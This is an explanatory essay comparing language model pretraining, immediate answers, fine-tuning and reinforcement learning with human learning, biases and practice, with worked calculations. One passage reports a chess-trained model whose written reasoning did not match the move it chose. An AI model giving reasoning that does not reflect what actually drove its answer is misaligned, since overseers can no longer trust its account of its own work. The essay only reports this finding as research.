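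The gap should be widest for unusual questions. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) propose that the human brain has a learned shortcut of limited capacity for turning questions into probabilities, and that it uses most of that capacity on common questions. On their account, this is why people sometimes give too little weight to background rates and sometimes too little to new evidence. In their experiment, they could produce either mistake by changing which questions people saw most often. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o should do well in Python and badly in a language with eight commands.

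There is also direct evidence that people store and reuse inferences. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, told 146 people about an army whose officers were being offered bribes. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if the officer's superior does and 0.3 if not, and the general at the top defects with probability 0.5. An easy question asks about an officer whose two subordinates have both defected. The answer is

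$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7^2}{0.5 \times 0.7^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2} \approx 0.845$$

A harder question asks about the general, given those two subordinates and one more officer. Somebody who remembers 0.845 can skip half the work. Among people who got the easy question first, answers to the two questions were modestly correlated (0.28). When the easy question came last, there was no such link, as the theory predicted. In a second experiment, people also answered the hard question faster if they had already done the easy one.

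The comparison with pretraining is weakest on who does the slow thinking. Gershman and Goodman's subjects worked out the easy answer themselves and then reused it. Tschantz and colleagues' network does something similar with pictures of handwritten digits. It makes a quick guess, improves it over many small steps, and uses the improved version to train its quick guesses. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* describes language models in these terms too, with the slow deliberation happening during training, but this isn't quite right for pretraining. A base model that can complete "17 × 24 =" never had to work out 408 slowly, because it trained on what people wrote down after doing so themselves.

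### Trillions of words of schooling

In Karpathy's textbook comparison, pretraining is the part where the student reads the chapters. The obvious problem is how much reading there is. A common estimate is that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, which makes 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of an English word per token, that is

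$$15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75 \approx 11 \times 10^{12}\ \text{words}$$

or more than 130,000 times as many as the most talked-to child hears. At 7 million words a year, the child would need about 1.6 million years to catch up. And Llama 3 dates from 2024. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 a year later.

Some of this gap exists because models learn things that children don't. A 12-year-old speaks one or two languages well but doesn't know tax law. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, makes a fairer comparison by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text, roughly as many as a child hears while growing up. In the first year, the winning models did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Those tests mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding, so a network can apparently learn a good deal of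 English from about as many words as a child hears. Models presumably need the rest of the trillions mainly for knowledge and for skills like programming.

BabyLM doesn't show that models learn as efficiently as children, though. Entrants could train models on the same text many times, and in the 2024 round scores rose strongly with the amount of training computation. Children also see and touch what people are talking about. Some 2024 entries trained on images as well as text, but none of them beat the organisers' baseline models.

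The competition also tested the schooling comparison more directly. Many of the 2023 entrants gave their models simple text before complicated text, just as teachers start with easy material. This mostly didn't help, though a few entrants saw small improvements. If pretraining were like schooling, this order should have helped in most cases.

What a model keeps from its reading is also unlike what a good student keeps. Patel did a calculation for the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, it has room for

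$$\frac{70 \times 10^{9} \times 16}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.07\ \text{bits}$$

for each token that it saw in pretraining. While it is answering a question, by contrast, it holds about 320 kilobytes of internal activity for every token in front of it, which is around 35 million times as much. These numbers measure storage space and not understanding, but they fit with Karpathy's description of a model's knowledge as a "hazy recollection" of the internet. He compares it to remembering a book from a year ago. If you ask a model about a book, you get something roughly correct, and if you paste in the chapter, you get a much better answer. Most people who have been to school will recognise the difference.

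In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever made a good case against comparing pretraining to schooling. He said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make some of the mistakes models make. He thought pretraining is an attempt to do the job of both childhood and evolution, but isn't much like either.

### A crude kind of evolution

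Karpathy argues that animals are a bad guide to building AI because evolution has already given them most of their abilities before they start to learn. A zebra, for example, can run after its mother a few minutes after birth. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they get a starting point by training models to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy calls this pretraining "crappy evolution" and says that the result is more like a ghost than an animal.

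Patel objected that evolution has to pass everything through DNA, and human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to describe every connection in a brain. So what evolution passes on can't include much knowledge and must be closer to a method for acquiring it. By contrast, the weights of a pretrained model contain the knowledge itself.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made a more careful version of this argument in 2019. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's larger figure allows a full byte per letter.) A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and it takes about 36 bits to pick out one neuron among 86 billion. A complete wiring list would therefore need around

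$$\frac{10^{14} \times 36}{6 \times 10^{9}} = 600{,}000$$

times as much space as the genome has. Zador concluded that the genome must contain compact rules for growing a brain. He didn't conclude that animals learn everything from experience. In his view most animal behaviour owes more to innate wiring than to clever learning, and the need to squeeze that wiring through the genome may be part of what makes it so useful.

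By this measure, pretraining looks very little like evolution. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times the capacity of the genome. If anything in AI corresponds to a genome, it is probably the short program that defines the network and how to train it. The trained weights are more like an adult brain.

Karpathy accepted most of Patel's point, but said that pretraining also builds the procedures that let a model learn from examples in its prompt, and that these procedures are the better match for what evolution provides. He would like to remove much of a model's knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls the cognitive core. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back by letting them rely on memory. Han and colleagues also want to separate knowledge from reasoning, with a reasoning network that looks things up in an external memory. *Context-Adaptive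 Inference* (2026) again uses the idea of amortised inference, describing training as spreading the work of adaptation over many tasks so that a model can adjust quickly to a new one.

Amodei told Patel that pretraining falls between evolution and the way a person learns over a lifetime. People get many of their assumptions about the world from evolution, while a model starts from random weights and is much closer to a blank slate, so it has more to learn and needs more data. He put learning from a prompt between a person's long-term and short-term learning, and added that no phase of a model's learning has to match a human one exactly.

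The weakness of this view is that a scale running from evolution to quick reactions has room for almost anything, which makes it hard to argue with. Its one substantive claim is that models need more data than people because they have to learn what people are born with. Sutskever gave a good reply to this in his interview. Evolution may well have prepared people for seeing, hearing and moving about, but it can't have prepared them for algebra or programming, which are far too recent, and people still learn those from much less data than models need. He took this as a sign that people may have a better way of learning. The reply isn't decisive, because programming could draw on much older abilities, such as language and planning. But it does mean that anyone who explains the gap by evolution has to say which inherited abilities make the difference.

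### Do animals imitate?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the more basic objection that animals don't learn from examples of the right thing to do, because nobody gives them any. They try things and find out what happens. A language model, in his view, learns what a person would say, which isn't the same as learning what will happen next in the world. Patel has a related worry, though he notes that it may not be Sutton's. He argues that a system with the real core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-built exercises to learn how to use Excel.

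Han and colleagues trained one program to play Go on a small 9×9 board, first by imitating games from 100 top players and then with reinforcement learning. Another program used reinforcement learning from the start and ended up stronger. The researchers think imitation leaves a program stuck near human ways of playing. They make the same argument about language models, which learn from text that often gives an answer without the reasoning behind it. They suspect these models would also reason better if they were trained with reinforcement learning from the start.

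Go is a favourable case for this argument because it has a clear winner and a small choice of moves. Han and colleagues acknowledge that learning language purely by reward is infeasible with about 40,000 possible tokens at each step, and they propose starting with simpler artificial tasks. Karpathy tried something similar at OpenAI, where he worked on a program that was supposed to learn to use web pages by pressing keys and clicking the mouse. It made no progress because it almost never received a reward. People now build such programs on top of language models, and they work much better. Models that started by imitating text have also produced new mathematics, so imitation hasn't kept them as close to their sources as the Go result might suggest.

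Sutton may still be right about animals, but Karpathy thinks even they are a poor example of learning from scratch, because much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing on schedule.

### Evolution as a forecast

Some people go further and use evolution to predict how AI will develop. Evolution improved brains slowly over a very long time, and then humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in comparatively little time. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that training might similarly produce a system that suddenly starts learning much faster than training could teach it.

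Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap had a specific cause which training doesn't share. An animal learns all its life, and nearly all of what it has learned is lost when it dies. Only its genes go on, and they change very slowly. If a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, that comes to

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26\ \text{billion}$$

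updates in a generation, against a single step of evolution. Human culture then found a way to save some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 gets through to the next generation, Pope estimates that culture moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

Developers put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the weights, rather than running billions of steps of learning, throwing away the result and then making one small change to the design. So there is no huge stock of wasted learning for a model to suddenly start saving. Pretraining also begins where Pope's story ends, since the training text is itself the culture that people have saved up. Pope thinks learning within a human lifetime is a much more informative comparison.

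This seems a strong argument against the forecast. One possible reply is that models, a bit like Pope's animals, also have a faster way of learning, from examples in a prompt, and lose what they learn when the conversation ends. But the scale is very different, because a single conversation uses a minute fraction of the computation that went into pretraining, whereas an animal's lifetime holds a billion times as many updates as evolution's one step. Pope thinks very fast progress could still come from AI systems that do AI research or that seek out new training data for themselves, and that people should judge both possibilities on evidence from AI.

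## Do immediate answers resemble human snap judgements?

If a model's immediate answers are like human intuitions, they should be wrong on the same kinds of questions. Psychologists have many questions that people tend to get wrong when they answer too quickly, and researchers have been testing language models on them since GPT-3.

### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball together cost a dollar and ten cents. The bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost?

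Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost a dollar ten, and the two together would come to a dollar twenty. If *x* is the price of the ball in cents, then

$$x + (x + 100) = 110$$

so 2*x* is 10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

*The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes Kahneman and Shane Frederick's explanation that the total splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents, and that ten cents is about the right size for an answer. People who answer ten cents have in effect solved 100 + *x* = 110, which is how *Adieu Bias* describes the same mistake in a problem about adults and children in a park. An equation of that form is correct for many everyday sums. In a control question from *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, a magazine and a banana cost 290 cents, the magazine costs 200, and the quick answer of 90 is correct. In the bat-and-ball problem, the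 quick answer is the first step towards the correct one, because 5 comes from subtracting 100 from 110 and then halving the result.

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) combined the problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of them, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people have to say how many days it took to cover half the lake. The tempting answer is 24, but the right one is 47. Of 3,428 people, mostly students, 33% got none of the three problems right and only 17% got them all.

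Frederick had good evidence that the wrong answer, 10 cents, comes first. People who wrote 5 cents had often crossed out 10 cents next to it, but nobody who wrote 10 cents had crossed out 5. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier, guessing that 92% of people would solve it, while those who got it right guessed 62%. And people did much better on a version that encourages calculation, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

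It is less clear that the wrong answer is an intuition. *Precise/not precise (PNP)* argues that people are mindlessly carrying out a calculation that the numbers bring to mind, since otherwise they wouldn't nearly all give the same wrong answer. Speed is also only part of the problem. Meyer and Frederick returned to the bat and ball in 2023 with 59 studies and over 73,000 participants, according to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. Meyer told CUHK Business School that first conclusions can be very hard to give up, even when people have put little thought into them and simple logic contradicts them. So the human mistake combines a tempting first answer with a failure to correct it.

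### Errors that grew and then vanished

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave 150 problems of this kind to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They also tested 455 people. They used new problems because the models' training text probably included the original ones and their solutions. One new problem, from an earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), replaces the bat and ball with a potato and a camera.

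The smallest models mostly gave answers that made little sense. Asked when a colony of bats that doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days would have half filled it, GPT-1 answered "a lot". The tempting kind of error, which here would be 30 days, made up less than 5% of the answers from these early models. It rose to 21% in a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and to between 70% and 90% in the largest versions, well above the human rate. Then it nearly disappeared:

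| | Correct | Tempting but wrong | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The rise makes sense because a model has to partly understand a question before the question can mislead it.

The fall is harder to explain because the ChatGPT models also usually wrote out their working, which GPT-3 hadn't done. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer, its accuracy dropped only from 95% to 88%, and its tempting errors rose from 0% to 10%. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy didn't change significantly. So most of the improvement was in the immediate answers. Making GPT-3-davinci-003 use algebra had a bigger effect, cutting its tempting errors from 80% to 29%, but other kinds of errors replaced more than half of those eliminated.

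The researchers describe the ChatGPT models as having well-developed intuitions, but acknowledge that the models may have seen enough similar problems in training to answer from memory. One of their experiments shows that two examples can be enough to greatly improve a model's score on one type of problem. In this type, 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, and the question is how long 4 people need for 4 jackets. The answer is always the time already given, so a model can get it right by copying a number. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3-davinci-003 went from 2% to 92% on these problems. It needed 30 examples to reach 78% on the potato-and-camera type, which requires a subtraction and a halving.

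Memory is a weaker explanation for the models' answers to a separate set of 50 trick questions, which have no common formula. Each question contains a false assumption. One, for example, asks where on their bodies whales have their gills. GPT-3-davinci-003 spotted the false assumption 18% of the time, ChatGPT-3.5 74% and ChatGPT-4 88%, while people fell for the trick 64% of the time.

The human-like phase was short and may not have been general. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) used a wider range of classic tasks and found that most of the models' wrong answers were not the ones people give. GPT-3.5 made human-like mistakes most often, but in only 21.7% of cases.

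### Believable conclusions

A more durable similarity is what psychologists call a content effect, in which people judge an argument's logic partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Many people accept the argument that all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. Far fewer accept that all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Both arguments have the same form, which is invalid because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, needn't include any students. In one classic experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

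In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to people and to several models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. They scored the models on the probabilities they gave to the possible answers, without a chain of thought first. Like people, every model judged arguments more accurately when the logically correct answer matched common beliefs. The models also tended to do worse on the items that people got wrong, even after the researchers controlled for problem type.

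The match was looser on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The cards worth turning over are the D and the 7, but people often choose the D and the 3, the two the rule mentions. They do better if the rule is that drinkers must be 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Realistic rules helped the models too. But the models made the human mistake less often than people did, and more often chose a card like the F, which can't test the rule.

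Content effects have shrunk in stronger models but have not quite disappeared. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that 12 of 14 models did better when logic matched intuition. The gap was 46.9 percentage points for a small Llama model and 0.8 points for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B. The thinking version of Qwen3-Next still had a gap of 28 points, so training a model to reason does not guarantee a small gap.

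### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparing different models mixes up the effects of training with those of thinking longer. Having one model answer both immediately and after thinking, with the same weights, separates these effects better.

Switching off the thinking mode may not produce an immediate answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found that with thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote some visible reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Across five models, strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time on such questions, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. So models in these experiments sometimes still reason with thinking switched off, though less than with it on.

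Reasoning helps most when a few written steps can settle the question. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measured the content effect, or how much believability sways a model's judgements of logic, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false conclusion, and its overall content effect was 0.35. With a chain of thought, the effect fell to 0.10. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.21 to 0.01. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports a similar improvement for confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what you already think. Qwen3 models trying to discover a hidden rule over several turns succeeded much more often with thinking on.

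*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models for six biases in judgement calls, using 30 short management scenarios. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant, such as a stray number, and the score measured how far that difference moved the model's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 provide the cleanest comparison because both can run with thinking off. Neither became reliably less biased with thinking on, but neither thought for long. Claude used about 600 tokens at most settings, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120.

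Only one of the six biases, anchoring, ran in the human direction. Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to move towards an irrelevant number, and the average shift was 0.163 of the scale, or about 1.6 steps on a scale of 11 options. People tend to choose the safe option when a choice is framed as gains and to gamble when the same choice is framed as losses, but framing shifted these models' choices the opposite way. With five scenarios per bias, the other results are too uncertain to say much about. Kraishan also told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

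Other studies of anchoring disagree about whether reasoning reduces it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, one of them on price negotiations, that found less anchoring in reasoning models. Lou and Sun (2026) found that it persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchoring number.

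In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 AI agents to buy groceries from a mock online shop, where they chose between two products in each of six categories. The agents ran on six models, with reasoning either off or set to high. Some versions of the shop had one product already selected, and others labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product was preselected or labelled, so an agent that ignored this would choose that product 50% of the time.

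Agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with high reasoning. The satisfaction label swayed 96% of choices with reasoning off and 98% with it on. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes what sways an agent without making it harder to sway. That is a fair description of the behaviour, but it is more reasonable to follow the satisfaction label than the preselection. Customer satisfaction is a decent reason to prefer one carton of milk to another, and an agent that thinks harder might rightly give it more weight. Preselection tells a shopper much less, so the 86% figure is stronger evidence that agents can still be swayed when they reason. Reasoning did raise the same models' accuracy on a letter-counting test, from 80.3% to 99.3%.

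People also make quick judgements about what others believe or want, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models on three tests of it. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, ran with reasoning on and off:

| Test | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
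| ToMATO (conversations) | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench (a broad mix) | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Longer reasoning does not consistently help models answer social questions. On HiToM, which tests beliefs about other people's beliefs, nested up to four levels deep, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues concluded that long deliberation hurts on hard social questions. They also found that some reasoning models did much better when the questions had no answer options, and that these models had been looking for the most likely option instead of working out the answer.

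Part of the harm may come from the limit on reply length. Gong and colleagues capped replies at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is about 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. On HiToM, the errors of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, are concentrated in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some of these replies may have been cut off before the model finished. Running out of tokens would also help explain why Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

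### Do similar errors mean similar processes?

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that GPT-3's tempting but wrong answers must have come from something like System 1, because the model had no built-in way to do anything slower. But this makes the label true almost by definition. The argument rules out written deliberation, but it doesn't establish whether the model went wrong for the same reasons a person would.

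The model may instead have seen the test before. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares classic probability puzzles with reworded versions, and many models did worse on the reworded ones. One puzzle is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another with no prize behind it. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door. In the paper's altered version, switching is wrong, but several models still recommended it. This is recognition in Simon's sense, since a familiar cue brought up a stored answer. The bat-and-ball problem is nearly the reverse, because it misleads people who have never seen it before.

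A model could also pick up a bias from people's writing, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways this might happen. The model may learn to repeat the bad inferences people write down, since it is trained to predict their text. Or the model and people may both learn the useful shortcut of trusting believable conclusions, because most of what people say and read is believable and the shortcut usually works. The second explanation would make the similarity much more interesting, and it fits Dasgupta's earlier theory that the brain tunes its learned shortcuts to common questions. Lampinen and colleagues propose testing the two explanations by changing the training data and seeing whether the bias changes.

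Neither explanation easily accounts for a bias that is the reverse of the human one. Kraishan speculates that fine-tuning models to give rational-sounding answers may have overcorrected the bias. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all made errors in judging word frequencies, and how much they erred depended on whether the prompt was in English, Hebrew or Russian. They mostly beat the human control group on the Wason task, but that task has been famous for decades, so they could easily have learned the answer in training.

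A model's internal activity gives more direct evidence of how it reaches an answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded this activity while models judged whether arguments were valid. The difference between the average activity for "valid" and "invalid" judgements gave them a direction in the space of possible activity. They found a second direction in the same way for statements the models judged true or false. The two directions had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the "true" direction to a model's activity could make it call an invalid argument valid. Models whose two directions were more similar also had larger content effects.

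This explains the models' error well without invoking two competing systems. Something similar could happen in people, whose brains might also represent truth and validity in related ways. But content effects in people are usually explained as slow reasoning failing to overrule a quick belief, and a model can show the same bias in an immediate answer, which involves no slow reasoning. When the models wrote a chain of thought, the bias mostly disappeared but the overlap remained, so writing out the steps apparently gets around the confusion without removing it.

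The most basic difference is that a model's computation per token is fixed, while people can stop early or keep thinking, which affects their results. In the Wason experiment, the slowest 15% of people, who took more than 80 seconds, were the only ones to beat chance on the realistic rules. The closest equivalent to response time in a model's immediate answer is its confidence, the gap in probability between its top answer and the next one. Lampinen and colleagues found that models were more confident on the logic problems that people answered faster, so some of the same problems seem to be hard for both. But a model doesn't use extra layers when its confidence is low, and if it has to answer in a single forward pass, it can't go back and check its answer, as someone who writes 10 cents for the bat-and-ball problem could have done.

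## Is fine-tuning like practising a skill?

Someone who keeps falling for the bat-and-ball problem can study solved problems of the same type, or work through unsolved ones and check the answers. People call both practice. In Karpathy's textbook analogy, studying solved problems corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, and working through unsolved ones corresponds to reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training work so differently that each needs its own comparison.

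### Learning from worked examples

In the 1980s the psychologist John Sweller found that beginners often learn more from reading solutions than from solving problems, which psychologists call the worked-example effect. Sweller and Cooper (1985), in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, gave school students pairs of similar equations to rearrange. Some students solved both equations in each pair, while others read a worked solution to one and solved only the other. In one experiment the readers finished training in about half a minute and the solvers in about three minutes, yet the readers then solved similar test problems in a little over half the time the solvers took. The advantage didn't extend to test problems with a different structure.

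According to Sweller, a beginner searching for a solution has to keep the goal, the current equation and several possible moves in mind, which leaves little attention for learning the method. Reading a solution frees up that attention because the beginner no longer has to search.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts the next token of a written solution, as in pretraining, so the training can't work by having the model search for one. The examples help because they show the model an approach it might rarely have taken by itself. Worked examples also help people in a way they can't help the model. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues found that the students who learned most from worked physics problems were those who explained each step to themselves. The fine-tuning loss gives a routine "therefore" the same weight as the step that solves the problem.

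The content of the fine-tuning examples also makes a difference. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human chess games and then fine-tuned them on chess puzzles. Some models saw only the winning moves, while others first saw working that showed ways the game might continue. Models of every size were better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt when they had seen only the winning moves. But among the larger models, those that had seen working solved more puzzles when they had 16 attempts, especially hard puzzles. A teacher might not expect the first result, but the second fits the classroom, where a student who has seen only final answers has little to fall back on when their first idea fails.

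*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) also used chess, with a language model of 7 billion weights, but its result fits the classroom comparison less well. Training on examples that gave only the best move was the best preparation for reinforcement learning and led to the strongest model, but that model then wrote reasoning that didn't match the move it chose. Teachers probably wouldn't expect the top pupil to be one who already has the answer and adds some working for the marker. Training on examples with several moves in a row led to about the same playing strength, with reasoning that did match.

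As students improve, the advantage of worked examples fades and can reverse, so teachers move on to problems. Developers usually follow the same order, with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, but for a different reason. A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. A good enough base model can skip the examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% through reinforcement learning alone. Its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the next version on a few thousand examples before reinforcement learning.

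### One update of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's method, group-relative policy optimisation, is widely used for problems with checkable answers, and Shen and colleagues used it too. (A "policy" is the model's way of choosing its next token.) The model attempts the same problem several times, and training compares the attempts.

Take Lambert's problem of adding up the prime numbers below 20, and suppose the model makes eight attempts. Two end in 77 and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The spread is the standard deviation:

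$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times (1 - 0.25)^2 + 6 \times (0 - 0.25)^2}{8}} \approx 0.433$$

Each attempt's advantage is its distance from the mean, divided by the spread. For attempt *i* with reward $r_i$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - 0.25}{0.433}$$

which is about +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The eight advantages add up to zero.

Training then changes the weights in roughly this direction:

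$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \times \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla \ln p(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

$T_i$ is the number of tokens in attempt *i*, and $\nabla \ln p$ is the change to the weights that would most quickly raise one token's probability. Tokens in the two correct attempts therefore become more likely, and tokens in the other six become less likely. The usual version also removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than about 20% in one update.

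A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when success is rare. If only one attempt in eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65. If seven had been correct, each correct one would have got +0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Every token in an attempt also shares the same advantage. If an attempt lists the eight primes correctly but makes a mistake in the last addition, every token gets −0.58, including those in the correct list. These unfair penalties average out over many problems, because correct lists turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but this takes a lot of attempts.

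### How much one mark can teach

Information theory puts a limit on what a right-or-wrong mark can tell the model. If the chance of success is *p*, the average information in the mark, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For the prime-number problem, where the model succeeds with probability *p* = 0.25, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides an average of 0.81 bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average is about 0.011 bits.

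Pretraining gives a model far more information than marking its attempts at problems does. GPT-4's average loss on OpenAI's code was about 0.91 nats, or 1.3 bits, per token. A 10,000-token piece of code would therefore carry about 13,000 bits that the model hadn't predicted, while an attempt of the same length at a hard problem gets one mark, which carries at most one bit. Karpathy, speaking to Patel, described learning from that mark as "sucking supervision through a straw".

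The comparison is a little unfair to reinforcement learning, because the single bit records whether the solution works, while many of the 13,000 bits describe details such as variable names. Still, there is some direct evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't need to store much. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) froze a model's weights and trained only a very small set of added ones. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, this worked as well as training all the weights.

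### Deliberate practice

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer interviewed violin students at a music academy in West Berlin for *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993). By the age of 18, the best students had practised for about 7,400 hours on average, the good students for about 5,300, and those training to be music teachers for about 3,400.

Ericsson counted only some playing as practice. Deliberate practice has a chosen goal, such as fixing a particular weakness, and is hard but not too hard. The student gets detailed feedback and tries again, usually on exercises a teacher or coach has picked.

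Reinforcement learning involves repetition, as practice does, and developers can adjust the difficulty as a coach would, often by filtering out problems that the model always or never solves. The rest of a coach's work is mostly missing. A violin teacher might notice that the bow slows down in bar 12 and set an exercise for that alone, whereas a right-or-wrong reward is like hearing at the end of a concert only that it was good or bad. The student can also think about what went wrong before playing again, but the model's attempts at a problem are independent of each other, and nothing in the update requires the model to work out why some of them failed. Some developers train a second model to score each step of a solution, which is closer to coaching.

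Ericsson's critics think he overstated the importance of practice. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined 88 studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sport. If they are right, performance depends a lot on the abilities people already have when they start practising. Fine-tuned models also depend a lot on what they learned earlier in training.

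### Practice curves

People usually improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Newell and Rosenbloom (1981), in *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice*, argued that the time *T* a person needs on the *N*th trial follows a power law:

$$T = B N^{-\alpha}$$

Under this law, each tenfold increase in practice cuts the time by the same factor. With α = 0.4, someone who takes 10 seconds on the first trial takes 4.0 seconds on the tenth, 1.6 on the hundredth and 0.63 on the thousandth.

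Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) disputed this in *The Power Law Repealed*. They reanalysed 40 data sets from 475 people, fitting curves to each learner separately. An exponential curve, in which each trial removes the same fraction of the time a person could still save, fitted better in every data set that hadn't been averaged. Averaging seems to have produced much of the evidence for the power law. If some people learn fast and others slowly, the group's average time falls steeply while the fast learners improve, then gently while the slow ones catch up. The average therefore looks like a power law even if no individual follows one.

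The most thorough measurements for reinforcement learning come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They describe a model's success rate *R* after an amount *C* of computation with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

The model starts at $R_0$, approaches a ceiling *A*, and is halfway between them when *C* equals $C_{\text{mid}}$. The exponent *B* sets how sharply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, the model has made 9% of its total gain at a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 91% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run and predicted the second half well.

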